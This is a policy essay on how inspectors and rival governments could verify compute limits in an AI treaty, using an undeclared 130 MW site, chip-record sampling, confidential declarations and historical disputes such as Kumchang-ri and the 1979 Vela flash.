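The undeclared 130 MW building may well have nothing to do with dangerous AI development. Companies hide new data centres from competitors and from people selling land, and governments hide computers from one another for reasons unrelated to AI. It makes sense for inspectors to start with explanations that public records can confirm or rule out, and to leave until last the possibility of a secret government project, which only a government can confirm.

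| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial data centre under a code name | Company filings, power contract and tenant all agree | No real business behind the name, and no tenant |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Machines that can only mine | AI chips on a fast network |
| Inference | Constant traffic with users; slow links between groups of chips | Little outside traffic; a training rhythm |
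| Scientific computing | Published results; outside researchers with accounts | No users or papers; far more power than known scientific machines |
| Classified government work | A government's word | Nothing that an outsider can see |

An ordinary explanation for a site's power use may stop being true. A mine or smelter already has land, a power supply and an accepted reason to draw steady power, so a violator could replace its machines with AI chips and change little on the outside. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted one.

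### Companies that want no publicity

Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* lists the usual signs of an unannounced American data centre. The plans have a code name such as Project Louie, the applicant is an obscure company, and the documents describe the site as "light industrial" or a "technology campus". Developers also often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Project Sail in Georgia, a planned campus of nine buildings and more than four million square feet, first appeared under the name Atlas Development, but the large property company Prologis is now developing it.

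Companies usually use code names for their sites to save money, because a landowner who learns that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies will ask for more. A code name is therefore almost no evidence of whether a site is breaking an agreement.

The records behind the names are more useful than the names themselves. A company registry may link the unknown applicant to other projects, an electricity regulator may have papers on the new substation, and the contract for 130 MW of power must have a signatory. If the people, dates and equipment match across these records, the building is probably an ordinary commercial project.

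Even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses its chips, because rental deals are sometimes secret, according to Epoch AI (quoted by 404 Media). A government investigating on its own territory can ask for the tenant's name in confidence, and a developer hiding only from competitors has little reason to refuse.

### Mining, inference and science

Inspectors can identify a bitcoin mine most quickly by looking inside, since most bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine. If the owner won't allow a visit, the mine's output is weaker evidence. Miners compete to guess a number, and the pools that share out their rewards measure how fast each member guesses. A mine that spends 20 joules on a trillion guesses would make 6.5 × 10¹⁸ guesses a second at 130 MW. Inspectors could ask the owner to cut the power at a time they choose, and the rate measured by the pool should fall by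 that amount. An owner with a real mine elsewhere could cheat by switching it off at the same time. Some people also mine other currencies on graphics chips, so finding AI chips doesn't rule out mining, but a miner has no use for the expensive network that training requires.

An owner who says the chips are answering customers' questions can show inspectors traffic records and invoices, and inspectors can check the power draw for the regular pattern that training produces. Scher and Thiergart favour a more physical check. The owner would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text, but not the updates that groups must exchange to train a model together.

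Suppose each group writes 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes a token, and inspectors allow a link ten times as fast, or 4 megabytes a second. One full update for a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take nearly three days to send. The limit would slow training less if the training method compressed its updates or sent them less often, so inspectors would have to lower the limit as those methods improved.

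Scientific research is an unlikely explanation for a building this large. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a standard set of equations, and its five fastest machines draw between 16 and 42 MW each, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Together they would use about 151 MW, not much more than the imagined building. It would be plausible that a 30 MW site was used for science, and published research or outside users could support that claim.

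But a scientific computer can also train AI models, so proof that a site does real science would not show that it never trains a forbidden model. The operators of LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that is the fastest on the list, say they use it for large-scale language model training (Maruccia, *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*). LineShine reached 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on a test that allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI (IT-Online, *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer*, 2026). At that speed, which training would rarely reach, it would need 35 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 146 days to perform 10²⁶.

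### Government computers that stayed out of sight

LineShine first appeared on the Top500 in June 2026, in first place. China had kept other leading machines off the list for years. These were exascale computers, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second.

*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cites an anonymous source who said the Sunway OceanLight machine had passed the Top500 test at exascale speed in March 2021. Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* reported that a second machine, Tianhe-3, ran the test in the same month. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* reported that Chinese researchers then helped confirm both machines by submitting results from them for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award.

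Official figures never followed. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that without test results, the machines' performance "remains a mystery". Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers with no exascale systems to be found* reports that a Chinese ranking also left them out.

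| Project | Power | How outsiders learned of it | What stayed secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunway OceanLight, China | 35 MW | Anonymous source, then prize submissions | Official test results |
| Tianhe-3, China | Not published | Press reports, then prize submissions | Official test results and power use |
| LineShine, China | 42 MW | Top500 entry in June 2026 | The machine, until then |
| Michigan–Los Alamos centre, United States (planned) | 50 MW, later up to 100 MW | University announcements and public meetings | The content of the classified work |

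China has never explained the secrecy. One possible reason is that the United States put the companies behind both machines' chips on a sanctions list a month after the tests. But the secrecy seems to have started earlier. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* cites a claim that China provisionally submitted two machines to the Top500 in 2019, either of which would have ranked first, and withdrew them before publication.

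At 35 MW, OceanLight is well above the size at which satellite searches become dependable. Yet according to public accounts, it was discovered through a leak and through scientists who wanted recognition. A satellite can show that a known research centre has a new building with heavy cooling, but not how fast the computer is or whether anyone uses it to train AI models. A secret training project would also have no reason to seek recognition by competing for a prize.

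The United States announces much of its government computing. APS News (2025) reports plans for nine new Energy Department supercomputers at three national laboratories, including one at Argonne that the department expects to be the largest AI supercomputer in its laboratory system. El Capitan, a 30 MW machine at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, ranks second on the public Top500 list, which shows that a government can publish a computer's size while keeping its work secret.

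Much about a project can be public even when the work is classified. The University of Michigan is planning a $1.25 billion centre in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The federal part would cover 240,000 square feet and include classified research, next to an academic part of about 50,000 square feet. The university announced the plan in December 2024, two months after its governing board approved the first purchase of land.

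At an open house in January 2026, a deputy director of Los Alamos later confirmed that nuclear weapons research would be a big part of the centre's mission, according to Defense Daily's *Proposed UMich Data Center Would Support Los Alamos Nuclear Weapons Research*. Michigan News Source reports that one of the two planned computers would process "secret restricted data". Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists says in Truthout's *Resistance Grows Against Michigan Data Center That Would Fuel Nuclear Weapons Research* that universities often work with weapons laboratories, but that this project's level of classification may set it apart.

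Someone who relied on the usual records could still misjudge the site. Its backup generators would cover only 10% of its load, so an analyst who judged its size by their capacity would mistake a 100 MW centre for a 10 MW one. The university says Los Alamos will contribute $300 million, but *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) reports a Los Alamos spokesperson as saying that the lab's parent agency has not included the classified centre in its budget plans for later years. An analyst who searched those plans would not find the project, even though it has its own website.

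Openness has not persuaded the neighbours either. *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn't Really a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) describes leaflets in which the university insists that the building is "NOT a commercial data center". The township's attorney told CBS News that "their word means nothing to us" and that nothing in the deed would stop the owners from changing the site's use (*University of Michigan chooses Ypsilanti Township site for research computing and data center*). If local officials don't believe the stated purpose, a rival government is even less likely to.

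### When the answer is "it is classified"

When a large computing site doesn't belong to a company, a cryptocurrency miner or a university, the government may say that the work inside is classified. That answer alone is not evidence either way, because a government training a forbidden model would give it just as readily. The answer may be true, since governments use large computers to simulate weapons and break codes. But they can't prove this to a rival by showing the results.

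Secret government projects will become harder to rule out if governments build more secret AI facilities. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but might be built as governments came to see AI as strategically important. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be politically difficult. Military sites can also have their own power. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce at least tens of megawatts of electricity, and electricity companies have no record of what they supply.

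Scher and colleagues reply that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could take the past few years of sales records from chip and server makers, pick a random sample of the chips listed, and ask to see them. If 100,000 of five million recorded chips had gone to a secret site under a false name, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Inspectors would have to sample chips rather than invoices, because a single invoice might cover all the chips at the secret site.

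This works even against a state that denies having the site, since the state must either produce the chip or explain its absence, but it depends on honest records. A government could order a domestic chipmaker to leave out a sale, and LineShine's processors, network and storage are all Chinese designs. Smuggled chips would also be missing from the buyer's records. The argument is therefore strongest against countries that depend on foreign chips and weakest against the United States and China, which have their own chip companies and matter most to a treaty.

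Another option is to give each country a declared allowance of chips for military work and not ask how they are used. An allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for the first 50 MW of a centre like Michigan's, and is about 0.25% of the world stock that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. The hidden project in the *AI 2040* scenario has the same share, which its creators consider tolerable for years if the rest of the agreement holds. But 50,000 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours, so the allowance is incompatible with the strictest proposals.

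An allowance for military chips also does little about a site that a state won't admit to. If outsiders find the site, the state can say that its chips fall within the allowance, and outsiders can't check this without counting all the state's other military chips. The state could therefore use the same allowance to excuse one secret site after another.

Countries could instead declare secret sites in confidence. In one step of a plan sketched by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. The countries would also notify each other before major training runs.

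A state could leave a site out of its report. But if the other side found the site, the fact that it was classified would no longer be a good excuse, because the state could have declared it confidentially. The omission would be a breach whatever the chips were used for.

A state that reports its sites risks giving a rival a list of targets. It could reduce this risk by handing over an encrypted list with a separate entry for each site, and revealing the key to an entry only if someone challenged that site. The decrypted entry would prove that the state had declared the site before anyone asked about it.

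Managed access goes further by letting inspectors in under restrictions that hide the sensitive part of the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a state cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. These rules suit a chemical plant better than a data centre, where inspectors come to examine the computers.

Inspectors could still do some checks without learning much about the work. They could count the chips, install cameras to make sure none left, and measure the speed of the links between them. If the site had only a few hundred AI chips, or none, they could rule out large-scale AI development there. If it had 100,000 on a fast network, they would need evidence of what the chips were computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using devices that both sides have examined to compare the chips' activity with the declared work and report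 only whether they match. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet, and a weapons laboratory would be one of the places least likely to accept it. A state that denies a site exists will not let inspectors in to install the devices.

The simplest rule would be to ban exemptions. The MIRI draft defines the clusters that inspectors must monitor by computing power alone, so it would include military clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The European energy-reporting rules, by contrast, exempt defence. Under the MIRI rule, a state that called an undeclared AI cluster classified would be admitting a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a breach of procedure.

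Neither rule would help find a site, but both would make a denial carry heavier consequences after someone else had found one, if the parties could agree on who should judge the case. A total ban on exemptions would probably also keep the nuclear powers from signing. Confidential declaration with managed access would require less of them, and it gives an honest government a way to respond that a guilty one would find harder to use. Of the five options, only chip records could expose a state that denies everything and whose site nobody has located.

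### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

A dispute of this kind arose in 1998, when American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, in breach of a 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear programme. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working there, and that the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. Some analysts thought nearby dams and a pipeline were for cooling. The evidence was consistent with a reactor, but also with a large tunnel built for any other purpose.

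The suspicion soon affected policy. North Korea fired a three-stage missile over Japan in August 1998, and Congress threatened to cut off money for the 1994 agreement. When American and North Korean officials discussed the site that December, the North Koreans said it was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it.

North Korea and the United States reached a deal on 16 March 1999. North Korea dropped its demand for cash, and the United States promised a potato-farming project, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. On 17 May, the day before the inspectors set off, the United States announced another 400,000 tons of food aid, bringing the year's total to 600,000.

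How much of this aid was given in exchange for access is debatable. NTI treats the food as what North Korea accepted instead of cash. The US government insisted that the food was humanitarian, and it had given 500,000 tons the year before without getting an inspection in return. The potato project had the clearest link to the deal. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2000), by Congress's auditors, says that the parties agreed on the project in April, after North Korea had accepted inspection, and that it included 100,000 tons of food for labourers. The first harvest was about 3,000 tons of potatoes, most in poor condition, compared with a possible 8,400 to 12,600 tons.

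*US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) includes the text of the State Department's report on the visit. A team of 14 reached the site on 20 May and finished on the evening of 22 May. After a tour with the local official in charge, they spent two days going back and forth through the tunnels on a route they had planned themselves. They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex, and photographed agreed buildings on the surface. Nearly all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to hide part of the site.

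On 28 May the State Department said there was no basis for concluding that North Korea had broken the 1994 agreement, and it published its full report on 25 June. North Korea took advantage of the finding, and its news agency said that the visit had put the United States "in an embarrassing position", as the Acronym Institute records.

The inspection showed that Kumchang-ri held no nuclear plant in May 1999, but it did not immediately settle whether the site ever had. Sceptics pointed to satellite images that showed more vehicles and people there before the visit, and suspected that North Korea had removed equipment. The State Department's spokesman replied that construction was not far enough along for anyone to expect nuclear equipment at the site. Under the March agreement, another American team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels unfinished, empty and unchanged, according to Washington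 File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). If North Korea had hidden equipment with the aim of bringing it back, it had not done so after a year.

The visits also revealed little about the rest of the country. Cole (2000) claims in *Korea* that North Korea refused to let inspectors see a second underground site nearby and denied that it existed. This is weak evidence, because it is a two-sentence news item without a named source. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon that it had built without telling inspectors.

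A data centre would be easier to judge than the tunnels in one way, because a government that removed 100,000 chips before a visit would still have to explain the large substation and cooling equipment left behind. Inspectors could reasonably clear a building that had never had either. But a data centre would also be harder to judge, because the chips could be running elsewhere and the finished model could leave on a few hard drives.

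Delay would also matter more. The Americans entered the site 65 days after North Korea agreed to the visit. In that time, the imagined building could perform more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the training compute of Grok-3. If the parties had to negotiate the terms of access after each alarm, a violator would have time to finish a training run.

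## Getting rivals to accept the finding

A quick inspection is possible only if the accused government accepts that there is something to inspect. Suppose the United States finds the imagined 130 MW building in China, or China finds it in the United States, and asks for an explanation. A government that doesn't want to act could reply that the data are wrong, that the accuser invented them, that the site is harmless, that its work is secret but lawful, or that the threshold is out of date. It could also try each reply in turn. Rules for dealing with these replies, like the trigger, are easier to agree on before a dispute.

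### Five denials and what would weaken them

A rival government can often plausibly claim that the data are wrong, because the methods for estimating a site's size and activity are sometimes inaccurate. Governments could test their instruments together at a declared site before any dispute. The owner would train a small model, run inference and then run a batch of tests, and analysts from both sides would write down what they thought each activity was before being told. A government could still blame a faulty instrument later, but it would have to explain why equipment it had approved worked in every trial.

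It would also help if each side had its own meter on the same power line. If each meter has a standard error of 1%, their readings of a 130 MW load should almost never differ by more than about 5.5 MW, which is three standard errors of the difference. A larger gap would mean one meter was broken or someone had tampered with it.

An accused government may instead claim that the evidence is fake. It can check a commercial satellite image by buying a picture of the same place from another company, but it cannot check an image from a spy satellite. Meters could sign each reading with a cryptographic key and send it to both governments at the same time, so that neither could alter the record. Intercepted messages and informants' reports are harder to share, because showing them may expose the source. An agreement could let such intelligence justify a request for an inspection, but not count as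 proof of a violation.

A government that says the building is a bitcoin mine or runs a chatbot may be telling the truth. The parties therefore need a list of the evidence required for each explanation, such as shutting off the power on request for a mine or providing traffic records for a chatbot. Without a list, the accused can offer whatever documents it likes and the accuser can reject them all. For secret but lawful work, confidential declarations made before any challenge would serve the same purpose.

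The accused may argue that a threshold is out of date because hundreds of ordinary companies now exceed it, while the accuser may argue that better algorithms have made much smaller clusters dangerous. If both governments have to approve every revision, the one that benefits from the old threshold will refuse. They could avoid this by adopting a timetable of changes that take effect unless both agree to stop them. But if the timetable followed a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 1,100 in two years. Satellites cannot reliably find sites that small, so the timetable would also have to specify what other evidence the governments would use.

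### The Vela flash of 1979

Even officials of one government can disagree about an anomaly when looking at the same data. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect secret nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes very briefly, dims while its shock wave hides the fireball, then brightens again. By the usual count, Vela satellites had recorded this pattern 41 times before, and other evidence had confirmed a nuclear test each time.

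A record of 41 correct detections out of 41 is statistically compatible with up to about 7% of detections being false alarms. The uncertainty about the 1979 flash was larger, because the earlier flashes came from countries that tested openly, and nobody had announced this one.

In October the intelligence agencies told the White House they had high confidence that there had been a small nuclear explosion, although air samples had shown no radioactive debris. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then asked a panel of outside scientists led by Jack Ruina of MIT to examine the evidence. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. In earlier tests, the satellite's two light sensors had given matching readings of the second pulse, but this time they did not. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit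 the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors from close by.

The Defense Intelligence Agency reached the opposite conclusion in a study the following month. The Naval Research Laboratory also reported underwater sounds that it attributed to an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. Carter had written in his diary in February that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test.

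The panel and the intelligence agencies disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. The panel considered whether the technical data pointed to a bomb, while the agencies could also consider who had the means and motive to test one. The White House had political reasons to prefer doubt, since a confirmed Israeli or South African test would have embarrassed it in an election year and created pressure for sanctions. This doesn't mean the scientists were biased, and the mismatch between the sensors was real. But officials already knew what was at stake when they chose the panel and its instructions, which gave critics an easy reason to dismiss its findings.

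Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued in 2018 that the underwater sounds, together with radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, were strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it must have come from a recent source. Their case is persuasive, but it came 39 years after the flash, and no government has admitted to a test.

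A government that wanted to avoid a similar dispute about compute could appoint a standing panel before any alarm. Its members would serve fixed terms, see the same raw data as the intelligence agencies, and have a duty to publish their estimate of the probability that an anomaly was a forbidden training run. Because the panel would already be in place, officials could not choose the experts after seeing the evidence, though they could still reject the estimate.

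### The tremors of June 2020

Rival governments can disagree even when they share a measuring system. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

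Connecticut Public (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. The suspicion was easy to raise because, as the Arms Control Association notes, DiNanno had referred to President Trump's announcement on nuclear testing just before he made the accusation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors and shares the data with the treaty's member states. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports two statements by the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd. On 6 February he said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February he said it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible because the signals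 were too weak for analysts to identify their cause. But someone who read only the first could think the CTBTO had cleared China, while someone who read only the second could think it had partly confirmed the accusation.

The data confirmed that the ground shook twice at the time the Americans gave, so China could not plausibly accuse them of inventing the signal. In its second statement, the CTBTO (2026) explained that its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that both events were far below that level. It said nobody could confidently assess the cause from these data alone. Ben Dando, an outside seismologist, likewise told NPR that he could neither confirm nor deny a test.

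An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity could produce a pair of tremors, but so could ordinary earthquakes, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* points out. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two tremors are nearly 60 km apart, much too far for a blast and the collapse of its cavity. However, the positions of such faint events can be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the distance is only weak evidence against an explosion.

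The American case also depends on a claim that China hid the blast. According to NDTV, DiNanno said China had used "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) explains that the air in the cavity absorbs much of the energy, which can reduce the seismic signal nearly 100-fold. Each step on the magnitude scale is a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so an explosion that registered as 2.75 could have registered as about 4.75 without the cavity.

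When an accusation includes concealment, a faint signal is no longer strong evidence against it. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: the event was too small for the network, analysts missed it, or it never happened. A compute alarm would have the same difficulty if a site's power draw showed no training rhythm, because the owner might have smoothed out the power draw or might not be training anything.

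A visit could have helped, and the test-ban treaty provides for inspections. But they can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more countries from a list of 44 to ratify it. China and the United States are among the nine.

An inspection in 2026 would also be too late for some evidence. Inspectors at a suspected test site would look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, but the accusation came more than five and a half years after the tremors. The Redwood Coast article speculates that better machine-learning analysis is one reason the event resurfaced. Analysts could reinterpret old power readings in the same way, so an agreement on compute should say how long both sides must keep their raw data and how old a finding can be and still trigger an inspection.

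### Threatening sabotage instead of proving the case

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that doesn't require a rival to accept any finding. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and they would have to convince only themselves that the threat was real. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled training runs, and go on to open cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Because every state would expect sabotage, none would try to race ahead.

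Whether the threat deters depends on how likely it is to succeed. If *p* is the chance that rivals notice a project and stop it in time, a state that weighs only its expected gains and losses will hold back when:

p > gain from success ÷ (gain from success + loss from sabotage)

If the gain were nine times the loss, *p* would have to exceed 90%. Rivals with a 95% chance of noticing the project would then also need a 95% chance of stopping it. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value success at much more than nine times the cost of its data centres.

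Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and electricity are poor guides to capability when algorithms keep improving, and a breakthrough could come too quickly for rivals to respond. Because of this poor visibility, a state may miss a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one because it fears that waiting would be fatal.

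Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by arguing that deterrence doesn't need perfect information, since large AI projects depend on huge data centres and many employees, and spies can get into companies with weak security. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends ways to reduce misunderstandings, including clear statements of what would provoke an attack and AI-assisted inspections that protect commercial secrets. It also says that states would have reasons to sabotage one another whether or not anyone endorsed the policy.

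The reply is more convincing for today's leading companies than for a secret government project with a small, carefully chosen staff. It also depends on secrets staying easy to steal, but every company that fears spies is trying to improve its security. A hidden project with very little compute may be too slow to matter, as *AI 2040* expects, but rivals would have to know the project's size to rely on that.

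Sabotage is a particularly bad response to unexplained compute. If one site in 1,000 were guilty, a state that attacked after every power-meter alarm would hit about as many innocent sites as guilty ones. Spying may give the attacker better grounds, but if the attacker can't show its evidence, other countries will see the attack as unprovoked. Inspection rights would make deterrence safer by giving a frightened government something to try before sabotage.

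### Arrangements that could survive a dispute

An agreement that relied on evidence would start with the shared forecasts of each site's normal use suggested earlier. Both governments would receive the raw data. If one government shared only its conclusions, the other would have to trust that government's analysts as well as its instruments.

Joint work on the instruments matters most where an error could favour one side. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. The accusation arose partly because rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with its own equipment, and in 1990 they agreed on new rules for checking the limit. A similar experiment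 with AI chips would be much cheaper, because it would take only a few hours at a data centre in each country.

The suspect would then have a fixed time to explain an anomaly, and if it gave no explanation, an inspection would follow automatically. The deadline has to be short because the imagined building, at 40% utilisation, could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a week. Even a three-day deadline would allow a violator to reach the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, though it would leave time to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

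The agreement could also require the site to cut its load to a tenth until its owner had answered. The site could then perform only about 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. An innocent owner would lose money, so the parties might reserve this step for undeclared sites or compensate owners whose explanations proved true.

Someone must also decide whether an inspection goes ahead. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to vote for a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, which makes it much harder for the suspect's allies to block. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country and must have access to the site within 108 hours of arriving, so the process could take as little as five days. The imagined building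 could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, compared with more than 2 × 10²⁶ in a delay as long as the one at Kumchang-ri.

No government has used a challenge inspection under the Convention, despite several public accusations. One reason may be that an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, which discourages governments from requesting one unless they are nearly certain of a violation. Frequent, routine inspections could reduce the embarrassment. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without having to make an accusation. A similar quota for data centres would also limit how much either country could use inspections to harass the other's companies.

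A treaty between only two countries has no neutral majority to vote. Each country would need an automatic right to a limited number of visits, with outside experts to judge disputes about access. Neither could physically force the other to admit inspectors. The agreement could at most discourage refusal by stating beforehand which inspections, chip sales or other benefits the refusing government would lose.

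The response should grow with the evidence, following the steps from questions to sanctions described earlier. Each unanswered question should lead automatically to the next step, so that a violator gains less by delaying.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents but have not published the arrangements. At their first attempt, in Switzerland in 2024, American officials came to discuss the risk of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". A Chinese official with that view would probably suspect that an American warning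 about unexplained compute use had the same purpose as the export controls.

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries, and that the two governments held a first AI dialogue in September.

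After a summit in Washington later that month, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese version used "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". These differences are small, but neither announcement defines an incident.

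US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

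Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control. It does not mention the channel. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said afterwards that the two would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

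Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

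In early December, the channel was a political commitment with no published procedure. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, at the G20 summit in Miami. Military contacts were more developed. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, and that a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces. Those meetings could serve as a model for regular technical contact on AI, although progress on a military agreement to prevent accidents has been slow.

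The channel may not cover unexplained compute. Bessent has described it as a way for each country to warn the other about serious incidents. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest it might be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country, or if an accidental cyberattack shut down a hospital. Under this model, a government would report its own accident, but responding to a compute alarm usually means asking the other side about something it has not reported.

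Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says that each country would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They could later use the same arrangements to ask about undeclared sites, especially if technical staff on both sides already knew each other. The first such question might be about a private company that was hiding from its own government, since both governments would want an answer and neither would have to admit to anything.

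### Rival governments and factions at home

A government that investigates a company on its own territory has powers that no treaty gives it over a rival. It can demand records, install a meter and get a search warrant, so it has little need for jointly built equipment. But some of its own officials may not want an answer. An agency might protect a project it funds, and a ministry might fear losing investment. Other officials may exaggerate a weak anomaly because it supports a policy they already want.

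American officials already disagree about China. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling it American chips, while Bessent takes a harder line. If an unexplained cluster were found in China, officials who wanted stricter export controls would have a reason to believe it was being used for dangerous AI development, and those who wanted to sell chips would have a reason to believe it was running a chatbot.

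| Arrangement | With a rival government | Inside one country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baselines agreed in advance | Prevent a dispute about what is normal | Make it harder for an agency to change its standard after an alarm |
| Shared raw data | Answer the charge that the accuser invented the evidence | Let agencies and outside scientists check one another's work |
| Jointly built meters | Important, because neither side trusts the other's | Rarely needed if an independent regulator controls the meter |
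| Duty to explain | Depends on penalties agreed beforehand | Courts can enforce it |
| Challenge inspections | Need the rival's consent, at least in the treaty | A search warrant does the same job |
| Responses that grow with the evidence | Let the parties agree on the first steps despite different suspicions | Can oblige reluctant officials to begin an investigation |

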